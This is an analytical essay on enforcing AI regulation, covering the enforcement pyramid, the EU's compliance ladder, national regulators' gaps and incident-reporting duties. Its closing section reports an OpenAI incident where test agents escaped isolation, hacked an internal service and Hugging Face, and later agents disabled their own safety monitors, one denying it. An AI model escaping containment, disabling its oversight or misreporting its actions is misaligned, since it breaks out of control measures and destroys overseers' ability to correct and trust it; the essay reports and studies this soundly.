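A penalty cannot make a company comply if the company cannot hire people with the necessary skills before the deadline. Suppose a new law gives ten companies six months to run a difficult test, and only three teams know how to do it. A larger fine will raise those teams' pay and may change which companies employ them, but seven companies will still be unable to comply. They can hold back their models, pay the fine, or hire someone to write a document that looks like an evaluation. Higher pay should eventually attract more people to the work, but perhaps only after several generations of models have been released and replaced.

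Supporters of penalties can answer that a company unable to test its model should not release it. That argument is persuasive for a frontier developer but harder to apply to a hospital that already depends on an AI system. It also leaves an understaffed regulator with nothing to do while it looks for analysts.

Detection is the other weak point. Suppose the regulator in the example loses its best analysts, and those who remain recognise only 4 per cent of poor evaluations instead of 40 per cent. Its chance of imposing the fine falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and the fine needed to deter the developer rises from €400 million to €4 billion. Few developers would believe that a small agency could impose such a sum and defend it in court. The regulator needs skilled staff before its threats can deter much, and the Commons committee itself says that the government cannot manage AI safety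 without assembling the right skills.

A company can also leave a country instead of paying. The Commons committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, and do so outside Britain's jurisdiction. If the developer in the land-register case earns €5 million a year in that country and has no assets there, the regulator cannot credibly threaten it with much more than the loss of those sales. That threat alone is unlikely to persuade the company to spend €40 million on testing. Regulators in a large market can make a stronger threat, so a small country may depend on foreign regulators for deterrence as well as for training.

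## The case for assistance backed by escalating penalties

The main argument for the escalating approach is that a regulator often cannot tell whether an organisation is unable or unwilling to comply until it has asked the organisation to do something.

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), the best-known version of this case, argues that a regulator should cooperate with a firm until it cheats, punish it when it does, and forgive it once it reforms. Many of the book's examples come from nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies.

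### Why start with persuasion

Game theorists call this rule tit-for-tat. John Scholz, whose work the book builds on, modelled regulation as a repeated game in which the firm complies or evades and the regulator is lenient or strict. Each can gain in a single round by exploiting the other's good behaviour, but both do better over many rounds if they cooperate. A regulator that copies the firm's last move loses only one round to a firm that keeps evading, and stays lenient with a firm that complies.

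The firm in Scholz's model cares only about money. Ayres and Braithwaite reach the same rule from interviews and observation, in which they found managers with other motives as well. Even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, profit-making nursing homes often agreed to expensive changes because the law required them or because the residents would benefit. Such managers resent a regulator who treats them as crooks. In one of the book's examples, a taxpayer misreads a rule and claims too large a deduction. If the auditor accuses him of cheating, he stops caring about the rule and sets out to win, but he is more likely to apologise and pay if the auditor assumes an honest mistake.

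Punishing first also wastes inspectors' time. Mine inspectors who prefer prosecution spend more time in court than in mines. Where technology changes quickly, detailed rules go out of date, so the regulator has to rely on firms to follow the purpose of the law. A firm that is fighting the regulator will look for loopholes instead, and AI developers would find many.

Penalties still matter, partly because of their effect on firms that never incur them. From his experience with American price controls in the Second World War, Chester Bowles reckoned that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would probably obey, but only if the threat of punishment for the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. These figures were an official's impression, and the proportions among AI companies could be quite different.

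A single firm can also fail to comply for several reasons at once. Braithwaite's *Improving Regulatory Compliance* (1993) lists six reasons why businesses break rules: they misunderstand the law, do not believe in it, think the procedures unfair, cannot afford to comply, face weak enforcement, or get too little pressure and support from bodies such as trade unions and industry associations. It quotes a review of tax audits of Australia's 100 largest companies, which found that non-compliance arose mainly because the companies and the tax office read the law differently. The audits had produced only one prosecution for evasion. But the review added that these companies had a strong motive to minimise tax and did so most successfully where the law was unclear. Both clearer law and a reason not to exploit its ambiguities would have helped.

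### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite arrange a regulator's options as a pyramid. Their example, which might suit workplace safety or nursing homes, has six levels:

1. persuasion;
2. a warning letter;
3. a civil fine;
4. criminal prosecution;
5. temporary suspension of the firm's licence, or closure of the plant;
6. permanent loss of the licence.

The shape represents how often the regulator uses each level, with the lowest levels used most. The regulator moves up when a firm still refuses after a warning and enough time to comply, and moves back down when the firm corrects the fault. Patience before escalating matters because other firms are judging whether the regulator is fair as well as tough. Moving back down rewards firms for reforming, which they would otherwise have little reason to do.

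A firm that ignores a friendly request knows that a warning comes next, then a fine, and finally the loss of its licence, which would put it out of business. The firm therefore has a reason to cooperate from an adviser's first visit, even if nobody mentions the licence. Ayres and Braithwaite claim that the more severe the final sanction, the more cases an agency can settle by persuasion.

Severe penalties are not enough by themselves, however. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air cannot use it over a minor breach, and the station knows this. The British committee's proposed power to take an AI service offline would have the same weakness if it stood alone, because no regulator would shut down a model that hospitals use just because a report was late. The pyramid's intermediate steps provide penalties that fit smaller breaches, and they also discourage stalling.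 A firm that expects to negotiate can gain by delaying, since it postpones the cost of complying and may win concessions, but under the pyramid delay brings larger fines and more inspections.

The top levels are also useful when no realistic fine would deter a firm. Braithwaite calls this a "deterrence trap". A fine large enough to deter the firm, such as the €4 billion that the invented AI developer would require, could bankrupt it and put its workers out of work. Braithwaite instead proposes removing the firm's ability to do harm, by withdrawing its licence or getting a court order that changes how it operates.

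A survey of 96 Australian agencies provides some evidence for the pyramid. One group of agencies had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The central bank could take over a commercial bank, for example, and drug regulators could keep a product off the market after its maker had spent a fortune developing it. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns". They admit that the data do not show how well the agencies achieved their goals, so it is unclear whether the agencies rarely used their powers because firms complied or because the agencies had grown too close to the firms.

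Starting at the bottom is also unwise in some cases. Tit-for-tat fails against a profit-seeking firm that will meet the regulator only once, because the regulator has no later round in which to punish it. Even one lost round may be too many with some AI systems. If a developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, the regulator cannot recall the copies by penalizing the developer later. A regulator needs to see the evidence before a release of that kind, however cooperative the developer has been.

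### What help adds to the deterrence condition

Help lowers the cost of complying, which is *C* in the deterrence condition. If *A* is the saving it brings, the condition becomes

*C − A < pF*

where *pF* is still the expected penalty, the chance of a fine times its size.

Suppose a company's AI software picks out benefit claims for fraud checks. The law requires a yearly test for errors and bias, which would cost the company €500,000. Skipping the test carries a 10 per cent chance of a €2 million fine. The regulator could supply testing tools and an adviser, which would save the company €150,000. It could also hire inspectors, who would raise the chance of a fine to 20 per cent.

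| Regulator's action | Cost of complying | Expected penalty | Does the company test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | €500,000 | €200,000 | No |
| Help only | €350,000 | €200,000 | No |
| Inspectors only | €500,000 | €400,000 | No |
| Both | €350,000 | €400,000 | Yes |

The table does not show that the regulator needs both help and inspections. Help worth more than €300,000 would be enough without any new inspectors, and a chance of detection above 25 per cent would be enough without any help. Anyone could construct a similar example for any two measures that push in the same direction. At most, the table suggests that a mixture may be cheaper, if the first few advisers and inspectors achieve more than later ones.

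A further claim is that assistance and penalties make each other more effective. The simplest reason is that a fine cannot get a company to run a test it is unable to run. Once an adviser has made the test possible, the fine can influence what the company does. The fine also gives the company a reason to accept the adviser and use the tools, which save it nothing if unused.

Helpers also learn where the faults are. Ayres and Braithwaite report that friendly, persuasive inspectors hear things that stern ones don't. Safety directors at coal mines took inspectors aside, told them what head office had refused to pay for, and asked them to insist on it. Suppose tips like these raise the chance of a fine in the invented case from 20 to 30 per cent. The expected penalty would then rise to €600,000, so the company would run the test even at the full cost of €500,000.

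The effect reverses if companies fear that advisers will pass information to inspectors, which is why some regulators keep the two apart. Whether help and penalties reinforce each other therefore depends on how regulators arrange them. The European Union (EU) has been combining them for decades.

### The European Union's ladder

Tallberg describes the EU's system for getting member states to follow its law as a "management-enforcement ladder". The European Commission, the EU's executive, runs most of it.

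The EU first tries to prevent violations. Its funds help governments pay for environmental protection and help struggling regions adjust to competition. New members get extra time to meet some rules, national officials spend time in other countries' administrations, and the Commission publishes guidance on rules that have caused confusion.

The second is monitoring. The Commission checks national laws itself, but most suspected breaches reach it through complaints from citizens, companies and other outsiders. It first discusses a suspected breach informally with the government, and this clears up many misunderstandings.

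Legal action comes third. The Commission sends a formal notice, then a "reasoned opinion" that sets out its legal case, and finally takes the government to the EU's Court of Justice. Each step embarrasses the government more. The Commission won about 90 per cent of the judgments, and the rulings also help everyone else by settling what the law means.

As a last step, the European Court of Justice has been able since 1993 to fine a member state that ignores its judgment. Between 1997 and 2000 the European Commission proposed fines in 21 cases, at rates from €6,000 to €264,000 a day. Only Greece, which was dumping waste in Crete, held out long enough to have to pay.

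Between 1978 and 2000 the Commission sent 15,577 formal notices. About 38 per cent of these cases went on to a reasoned opinion, and 11 per cent reached the Court. The number of cases fell at each stage, as in an enforcement pyramid, but the figures do not show why. A government may have given in to the threat or finally found the staff to draft the law, or the Commission may have decided that its case was weak. Most proceedings also concerned missing or faulty national legislation, which is much easier to detect than bad practice.

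The introduction of fines offers a better test. Before 1993 the Court could issue the same rulings, but governments ignored a growing number of them. Once the Commission could ask for fines, it began to clear the backlog, including a French case in which the judgment was eleven years old. The Commission also streamlined its procedures in the 1990s and publicised offenders more systematically, so the fines may not be the only cause.

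Tallberg finds that inability and unwillingness to comply were both among the causes of the breaches. Finland's central government could not pass certain laws for the self-governing Åland Islands, and the Commission opened many proceedings against it. After Finland found a way around the problem, the number of proceedings fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999. Spain, by contrast, refused to carry out air-pollution rules modelled on Germany's because upgrading its system would have cost too much.

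He finds a similar pattern outside the EU. When the World Trade Organization (WTO) ended the losing side's power to block a ruling, the number of disputes rose from fewer than five a year to about thirty. But WTO sanctions only compensate the injured party, so a rich member can accept them and continue the violation, as the EU did when it accepted retaliation and kept its ban on hormone-treated beef. Under the ozone agreement, money and discussion resolved most failures to comply, but persistent ones, such as Russia's, ended only after associated institutions threatened penalties.

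These cases are good evidence that threats make assistance more effective, but weaker evidence that assistance makes threats more effective, because in each of Tallberg's before-and-after comparisons an overseer added penalties to a system that already offered help or discussion. He also cites a set of studies of environmental agreements, in which sanctions worked especially well when they consisted of withdrawing assistance. This suggests that assistance can strengthen threats, since an overseer that provides help can also withdraw it.

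### When the Commission relied more on dialogue

In 2008 the Commission turned the informal conversation into a procedure called EU Pilot. It would raise a suspected breach with the government before starting formal proceedings, and each side would have ten weeks to respond to the other. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Enforcing EU law* (2024), 74 per cent of the dialogues that closed between 2012 and 2023 ended with the state complying, without a formal case.

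That success rate supports the case for gentle first steps, but the dialogues became very slow. Their average length rose from 9 months in 2012 to almost 35 in 2020 and was still 28.4 in 2023, partly because the Commission closed many old cases that year. In 2023 governments replied in about nine weeks on average, and the Commission then took 64 weeks to assess their replies, so governments were not the main cause of the delay. The auditors found no correlation between a Commission department's caseload and the time it took.

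Slow persuasion weakens the threat behind it. In December 2012 the Commission received a complaint that France was breaking EU rules on the free movement of citizens' families. The dialogue began five months later and ended in January 2015 with nothing corrected. The Commission had all the escalating steps available, but it waited four and a half years, until July 2019, to open formal proceedings. France changed its law in May 2021.

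*Where Have the Guardians Gone?* (Kelemen and Pavone 2023) argues that the Commission deliberately held back from enforcement. Formal cases fell steeply after 2004, although ten countries joined the EU that year. According to the paper, the Commission's leaders needed governments to support their legislative proposals and feared losing that support if they prosecuted those governments. If so, the promise of dialogue gave the Commission a respectable reason to stop enforcing.

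Fewer prosecutions could also mean better compliance. *Why Noncompliance* (Börzel, 2021) argues that states have broken EU law less often since the 1990s. Case counts cannot confirm this, because they also depend on how much law exists and how many staff the Commission has to pursue breaches, as Tallberg warned about earlier figures.

The European Court of Auditors reports that the Commission pursued 26.6 per cent of the eligible complaints it received in 2012, but only 5.4 per cent in 2023. Both figures include complaints pursued through EU Pilot, so a shift from formal to informal cases cannot explain the fall. Weaker complaints might explain some of it, as might the Commission's 2017 decision to concentrate on serious breaches. Even so, the fall fits Kelemen and Pavone's account better than the view that dialogue simply replaced litigation. We would need an independent sample of breaches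 to know whether compliance had improved.

The same audit shows that fines do not always bring quick compliance. By the end of 2023 the Court had imposed fines in 47 cases. In 31 of them the state complied, on average 1.3 years later. The other 16 were still open, and in 13 of those the state had been paying for more than three years. The Commission says that such breaches can take many years to fix, particularly where they require new infrastructure or heavy investment. If that is right, these states need engineers and money as well as a fine, and an overseer should keep providing help after it imposes penalties.

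### Whether friendly regulators get captured

A regulator that deals with the same firms year after year may come to see things their way and end up serving them instead of the public, which students of regulation call capture. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the conditions that produce cooperation also produce capture and corruption. A captured regulator can keep every level of the pyramid on paper but never go above the bottom one, and an outsider who sees only its patience may mistake it for a benign big gun.

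Their remedy is to bring in a third party, such as a trade union or a consumer group. It would get all the regulator's information, a seat at the negotiations, and the same right as the regulator to take a firm to court. A firm would then have to win over the third party as well as the inspector, and an inspector who let a breach pass would know that somebody else could prosecute it. If the third party also became too friendly with firms, other groups could compete to replace it.

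The EU has part of this arrangement. Tallberg explains that citizens and companies can sue their own governments in national courts for breaking EU law and can win compensation. The Commission may ignore their complaints, but it cannot stop them from suing. But citizens and companies do not get to see the Commission's negotiations with their government.

For AI, the difficult part is giving outside groups information they can use. A miner can see a cracked roof, but few unions or consumer groups can read an AI agent's logs, and a company will object that wider access puts its secrets and its customers' data at risk. Some of the material could also help an attacker. Limiting access to vetted outsiders in a secure reading room could partly answer the company's objection. But they would be a small group of specialists, and many might hope to work for the company one day.

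### Whether a small regulator can climb the pyramid

The other serious objection is that the pyramid suits rich countries. It requires advisers at the bottom, inspectors and lawyers in the middle, and a government willing to close a business at the top. The regulator in the land-register case might have only two officials who can give advice, and a statutory power to ban the company that nobody expects the regulator to use. The AI Act also combines help with penalties, but the EU's large market makes its penalties more credible.

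A regulator with weak penalties can achieve some compliance by bluffing. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss Keith Hawkins's 1984 study of British water-pollution inspectors, who could expect the courts to impose only trivial fines. The inspectors talked instead about the humiliation of a court appearance and presented each enforcement step as leading inevitably to the next. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that the bluff would last long in a country where companies are quicker to go to court. A frontier developer has plenty of lawyers, and if the regulator lost one case, every other company would learn how weak the threat was.

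Braithwaite offered a better answer in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies* (2006). A weak state can escalate by recruiting allies instead of imposing harsher penalties itself. Each step brings in another organisation with some influence over the firm, such as an industry association, a campaign group or a foreign regulator. After the land-register breach, the regulator could begin by asking the company for its logs. If the company refused, the regulator could tell the company's other government customers, then the data-protection authorities in its larger markets, and then the authorities in its home country.

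Enlisting allies costs a small country far less than building a full enforcement pyramid, and it may frighten the company more than any fine the country could impose. But the allies have their own priorities, and the company's home government may be proud of it or dependent on it. Allies also take time to persuade, and the company may delete the AI agent's records in the meantime, so the regulator needs agreements with them in place before an incident.

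## What national regulators lack

The small regulator in the land-register case could be short of money, staff, testing tools, access to the model, legal powers, or working arrangements with other agencies. Two surveys from the second half of 2026 help show which shortages are common. One covers the laws and official guidance of 20 jurisdictions, and the other covers public evidence of what 24 countries have set up and used.

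### Legal powers and access

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined places that have to govern models built elsewhere. They chose the European Union and nineteen others, from Britain and Japan to Kenya and Peru. On outside estimates, no company based in any of them had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier models. (France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere fall below it.)

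Five researchers searched official sources in June and July 2026 for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. A language model helped extract about four-fifths of the entries, and the researchers checked each one against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction. When a completed search found no provision on a subject, the researchers recorded the absence so that readers could distinguish it from incomplete research.

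The search found 382 provisions in 101 documents, but only 85 (22 per cent) are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of these, and about half the jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. Britain has twelve, all in its laws on online safety and crime, and none of them imposes a duty on providers of general-purpose models.

Evaluation has even less legal backing. Of the 136 provisions on it, six are binding, and only two of those, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law on AI, require a developer to test its model. Ninety provisions provide for self-assessment and thirty allow for an independent tester, with some offering a choice between the two. Most of the provisions name a kind of test without specifying what counts as a pass, so a regulator with excellent testers might still have no legal basis for failing a model.

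The documents name 144 public bodies with some part in governing AI. Governments created 31 of them specifically for that purpose, and the rest are mostly existing ministries, financial supervisors and data-protection authorities. Schwab and colleagues class nine of the 144 as dedicated AI regulators, but five of these are the British, Canadian, German, Indian and Australian institutes, which have no enforcement powers. Only four of the 31 AI-specific bodies have such powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill.

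Eleven jurisdictions have a body whose job includes evaluating models, but only the AI Office can act on the results. It can demand information, run its own evaluation, and require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. The British institute lacks these powers, and better training for its staff would not provide them. The Commons committee wants a new regulator to have them.

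Other agencies do have power, and some have started to apply it to AI. A central bank can tell the banks it supervises how to manage AI systems, and an expert on the Emirates told the researchers that a bank that ignored such guidance would risk its licence. But this authority covers only the agency's original field. If an AI agent breaks into a land register without causing a suspicious payment or an outage at a bank, a financial supervisor has no grounds to act.

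Governments can also set conditions on the AI they buy. Japan's purchasing guideline requires companies that sell generative AI to the government to have it tested before release and again after a major update. A small country can therefore use contracts to secure some of the access it has no law to demand, but this would not help with an agent that someone else bought.

The mapping covers law as written, and Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that practice can differ. Japan has no binding provisions, yet a Japanese interviewee said that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The researchers recorded which powers each body has, but not whether it has the staff or money to use them. They left out defence, chose jurisdictions for variety rather than as a representative sample, and built their categories partly from EU law, which favours the EU in any comparison. They usually counted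 each section of a document as one provision, so the 22 per cent reflects how much governments have written more than how strictly they regulate. The finding that only two binding provisions require developers to test their models is more reliable because it depends little on how the researchers divided the text.

### Staff, tools and money

The World Internet Conference's readiness assessment comes closer to measuring what countries can do. Zeng Yi, of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the programme behind it. Its writers came from the conference and from Chinese universities and institutes, and its contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, which have a stake in how governments regulate AI.

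The assessment covers 22 indicators, using public evidence up to 31 August 2026. It rates each country on each indicator from S (highest) to D (lowest) but gives no overall score. It treats S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". The table shows how many of the 24 countries reached S or A on nine of the indicators.

| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
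| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies and shared standards | 14 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Organisation and resources for governing AI | 7 |
| Cross-border notification and joint exercises | 7 |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | 6 |
| Registering, auditing and logging AI systems | 6 |
| Controlling how companies deploy AI | 5 |

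Governments do best at tasks they can carry out through committees and publications. Sixteen countries monitor AI risks to a reasonable standard, but only six have a reliable way to learn about AI incidents. To reach tier A on incident reporting, a country needed an official channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record since 2024 of an authority receiving or handling a specific AI incident.

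Around 40 per cent of countries reached tier S or A on incident response. To reach tier A, a country needed an emergency plan that covered AI, at least one exercise or response to a real incident, and some evidence of coordination, recovery or later improvement. Because an exercise could meet the second requirement, some countries may have qualified without ever dealing with an AI incident.

Fewer than 40 per cent reached those tiers on red teaming and evaluation. Tier A required published tests of whole AI systems or agents, plus either published red-team results or both pre-release assessment rules and official guidance on methods. The results could come from companies as well as public bodies, so a country whose AI companies publish their results can score well even if its regulator employs no testers.

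The assessment is also biased against governments that publish little. The researchers marked an indicator as unmet when they found no evidence, so these governments may be better prepared than they look. The 13 high-income countries were better prepared overall than the other 11. The poorest group contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, which are too few and too different from one another to tell us much about poor countries in general.

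Countries' funding is hard to compare. In the budgets that Dias collected, Britain's figure is more than thirty times India's, but India's is a starting allocation for a field of work, while Britain's is what one institution received in a year. The readiness assessment doesn't resolve this, because a country could reach tier A on organisation and resources without publishing a budget.

Even a well-funded regulator may lack people with the right expertise. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that overseeing agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments currently struggle to provide. The AI Office has more power over developers than any other body in the twenty-jurisdiction mapping, but it has contracted METR, a private evaluator, to help with its methods for assessing loss of control. Schwab and colleagues also cite an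 analysis by Iradukunda, which argues that the Office has too few resources for its mandate and may end up letting companies lead the implementation of their own code.

Canada has the opposite imbalance. An expert there told the researchers that the national research council had recently advertised for a team to evaluate frontier models, but the expert did not expect the government to pass a general AI law. The expert also said that Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because the main frontier developers have not signed it.

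### Coordination

The EU divides enforcement of the AI Act between the AI Office and national market surveillance authorities, the agencies that check products on sale. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents make it harder to tell which body is responsible and could delay action. An agent may use one company's model, run inside a second company's product and cause harm through a third company's tools, in several countries at once.

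Thresholds differ between countries too. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect a whole society or market, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also meet two other conditions. A model between the two thresholds is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but falls outside the South Korean category.

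Information often stays with whoever produced it. Fewer than a quarter of the mapping's risk-assessment provisions require anyone to send the assessment to a named authority. Similarly, 56 per cent of the prohibitions do not specify how to detect a breach.

### Who must report what, and how fast

To work, a duty to report needs a recipient, an event that triggers it, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. Without a deadline, a company that has not reported can claim that it still plans to.

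Schwab and colleagues covered twenty jurisdictions and found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of incident reporting. They also recorded 78 absences, which seem mostly to be documents that deal with AI but contain nothing on reporting. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Of the 27 provisions, 19 state no consequence for failing to report, and only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Two of these are EU provisions, and the third applies to generative AI in Brazil's courts.

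The mapping excludes the United States, where California has a law of its own. The main duties on the companies that build or supply AI are these:

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National authorities, or the AI Office for some providers | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others |
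| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed it | Serious incidents | AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most others |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |

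New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier developers, will give them 72 hours to report to the state.

The code turns Article 55's vague wording into a timetable, but only for the companies that signed it. Schwab and colleagues count Article 73 as in force, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, so Article 73 may produce few reports before then.

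South Korea's law puts binding duties on developers but gives them no channel for reporting incidents. The country's only reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines that call for financial companies to tell their supervisor about AI incidents. The government was consulting on a further rule for the most powerful models when the mapping closed.

None of these laws would directly help the regulator in the land-register case. A developer might have to report the breach to authorities in Brussels or Sacramento, but these laws would not require it to tell the country whose register its agent entered.

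India has deliberately separated reporting from punishment. Its AI guidelines describe a national incident database in which a report would carry no threat of penalty, and a committee of its central bank recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" for financial firms. Both apply to AI the argument that putting assistance first encourages disclosure. If serious near misses reach the Indian database but not systems that can impose fines, that will be the first good evidence from AI for this argument.

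### What the recipient can do with a report

An authority that receives a report has to decide how far to pass it on. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. An assessor works through them in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does the incident belong to an excluded field, such as military use?
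3. Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did somebody steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these justifies immediate escalation, even if nobody has come to harm.
4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones, so that the assessor should consider them together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
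6. Does containing it take more than one country?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The assessor then escalates the incident, discards it, or sends an alert, which means sharing information or offering help to build capacity. A report can therefore bring assistance to the country that files it, as well as trouble for the company that caused the incident.

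Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. They escalated five, sent alerts for two and discarded three. The criteria worked best on sudden, serious events with a clear chain of causes, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. Harder cases revealed four weaknesses in existing laws.

Most triggers require confirmed harm. A developer may discover that a model has helped someone with a weapon but never learn what that person did next. Under the paper's interpretation of SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if death, injury or property damage follows.

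The laws also treat incidents one at a time. At its peak, xAI's Grok generated about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual fake images of people an hour. Each image might look like a moderate harm, but together they did severe harm. EU rules already require banks to group computer failures that share a cause.

Some thresholds are difficult to apply. Under the AI Act, a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights can be a serious incident, so a developer would have to work out which laws apply and what a breach would look like in its own data. California's thresholds are clear but very high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. A breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would not meet them.

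The fourth weakness concerns harm that occurs without a distinct incident to mark its beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers agree on categories for such harms, so that an authority can act when the rate rises abnormally, much as banks watch for unusual losses from fraud.

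They designed the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the answers, so their exercise cannot show how often the criteria would succeed. It is better evidence that the criteria can fail, because one convincing case is enough to show a gap. Two of them, Schwab and Machado, also worked on the twenty-jurisdiction mapping, so agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

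Under the third question, the land-register breach would go straight to an international response if the developer had lost control of its agent, but it might lead only to an alert if a customer had told the agent to break in. The regulator cannot tell which happened without the agent's logs, which the company holds.

Even when reports are sorted correctly, no body in the mapping has the job of comparing them across developers. Every reporting duty in the mapping concerns what one organisation can see within its own operations. If three companies' agents broke into land registers through the same flaw, each company could file a perfect report without anyone noticing the connection.

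### Which gaps assistance can fill

Outsiders can contribute something towards every gap, but some contributions are useless until the country makes a decision of its own.

| Gap | What outsiders can supply | What the country has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Grants for equipment and first salaries | A budget that continues after the grant |
| Staff | Training and seconded experts | Permanent posts and pay that keeps people |
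| Tools | Tests, software and cloud computing | A choice of which risks matter, and knowledge of local languages |
| Model access | Results from a partner institute | A law or purchasing contract that makes access compulsory |
| Legal powers | Draft laws and reporting forms | A vote in the legislature |
| Coordination | Joint exercises and foreign contacts | A decision about who leads and who may share data |

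A country may be able to fill the legal gap without a whole AI law. Schwab and colleagues argue that some existing rules lack only one part, such as an inspector for a prohibition that nobody monitors. Dubai's financial centre had conditional prohibitions on certain AI systems from 2023, and in 2026 it added a scheme for certifying that systems meet the conditions. By the same reasoning, a country with a capable testing institute and a strong consumer or financial regulator could pass a short law requiring the regulator to act on the institute's findings. That would be quicker than creating a new authority, but it would cover only companies already within the regulator's jurisdiction.

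The same arrangement can work between countries. A country that keeps its own incident records, sorted by the categories in the EU's code, could send them to the AI Office, which may then use its powers over a developer that the smaller country has no power over. However, the Office would act for European reasons, and the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda.

Legal assistance is less useful where the country already has a draft. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have written bills that would put demanding duties on AI providers, but none had passed when the mapping closed. Brazil's had been before its legislature for more than three years. Chile's government based its revised text closely on the EU's AI Act, but universities, companies and civil-society groups all opposed it at the public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Foreign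 lawyers could improve the wording of such a bill, but in Chile the lack of political support is a bigger obstacle than the drafting.

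## What AI developers lack

Frontier developers already have most of the resources that a small regulator lacks. Yet in 2026 their agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and sometimes nobody noticed for weeks. If the developers were unable to prevent or promptly detect the break-ins, they needed help. If they were confused about what was required, they needed clearer rules, and if they chose not to act, they needed the threat of a penalty.

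### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, so it relied on keeping the agents away from the internet. That isolation failed, and the agents attacked Hugging Face. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an unofficial message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
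- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, after an internal service failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.
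- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the intrusion.
- On 19 July, another alarm led OpenAI to investigate. The next day it connected its agents with the intrusion, told Hugging Face and began containment. It told the public on 21 July.

The alarm that started OpenAI's investigation therefore came eleven days after the escape. OpenAI warned Hugging Face nine days after the attack began, by which time Hugging Face had already discovered the intrusion itself. Almost all of the delay came before OpenAI's investigators made the connection, since they told Hugging Face the same day.

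There had been three earlier warnings, so it is hard to blame a lack of alarms. In June, on-call staff knew that agents were misusing an internal service, and they let the test continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the agents were communicating, or how much that mattered. The company says such behaviour does not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incident. It is now specifying which behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a test. The rule was unclear, but OpenAI could have clarified it itself.

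Tools were also part of the problem. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it used them mainly on internal coding agents and much less on research. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though that estimate benefits from hindsight because the company improved its detection after learning what to look for. Still, extending an existing tool is easier than inventing one, which suggests that the limited monitoring of research reflected priorities as well as ability.

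OpenAI also closed off network connections, put risky work in stronger isolation, and stopped all training and use of the model most responsible. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

The problem continued after the repairs. On 3 and 6 October, agents working on internal coding jobs disabled or removed safety monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). One agent then denied doing so. OpenAI disclosed the cases on 20 October and admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. A fine cannot produce that explanation, but it could discourage a company from giving agents access to their own monitors until one is found.

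### Evidence that developers had a choice

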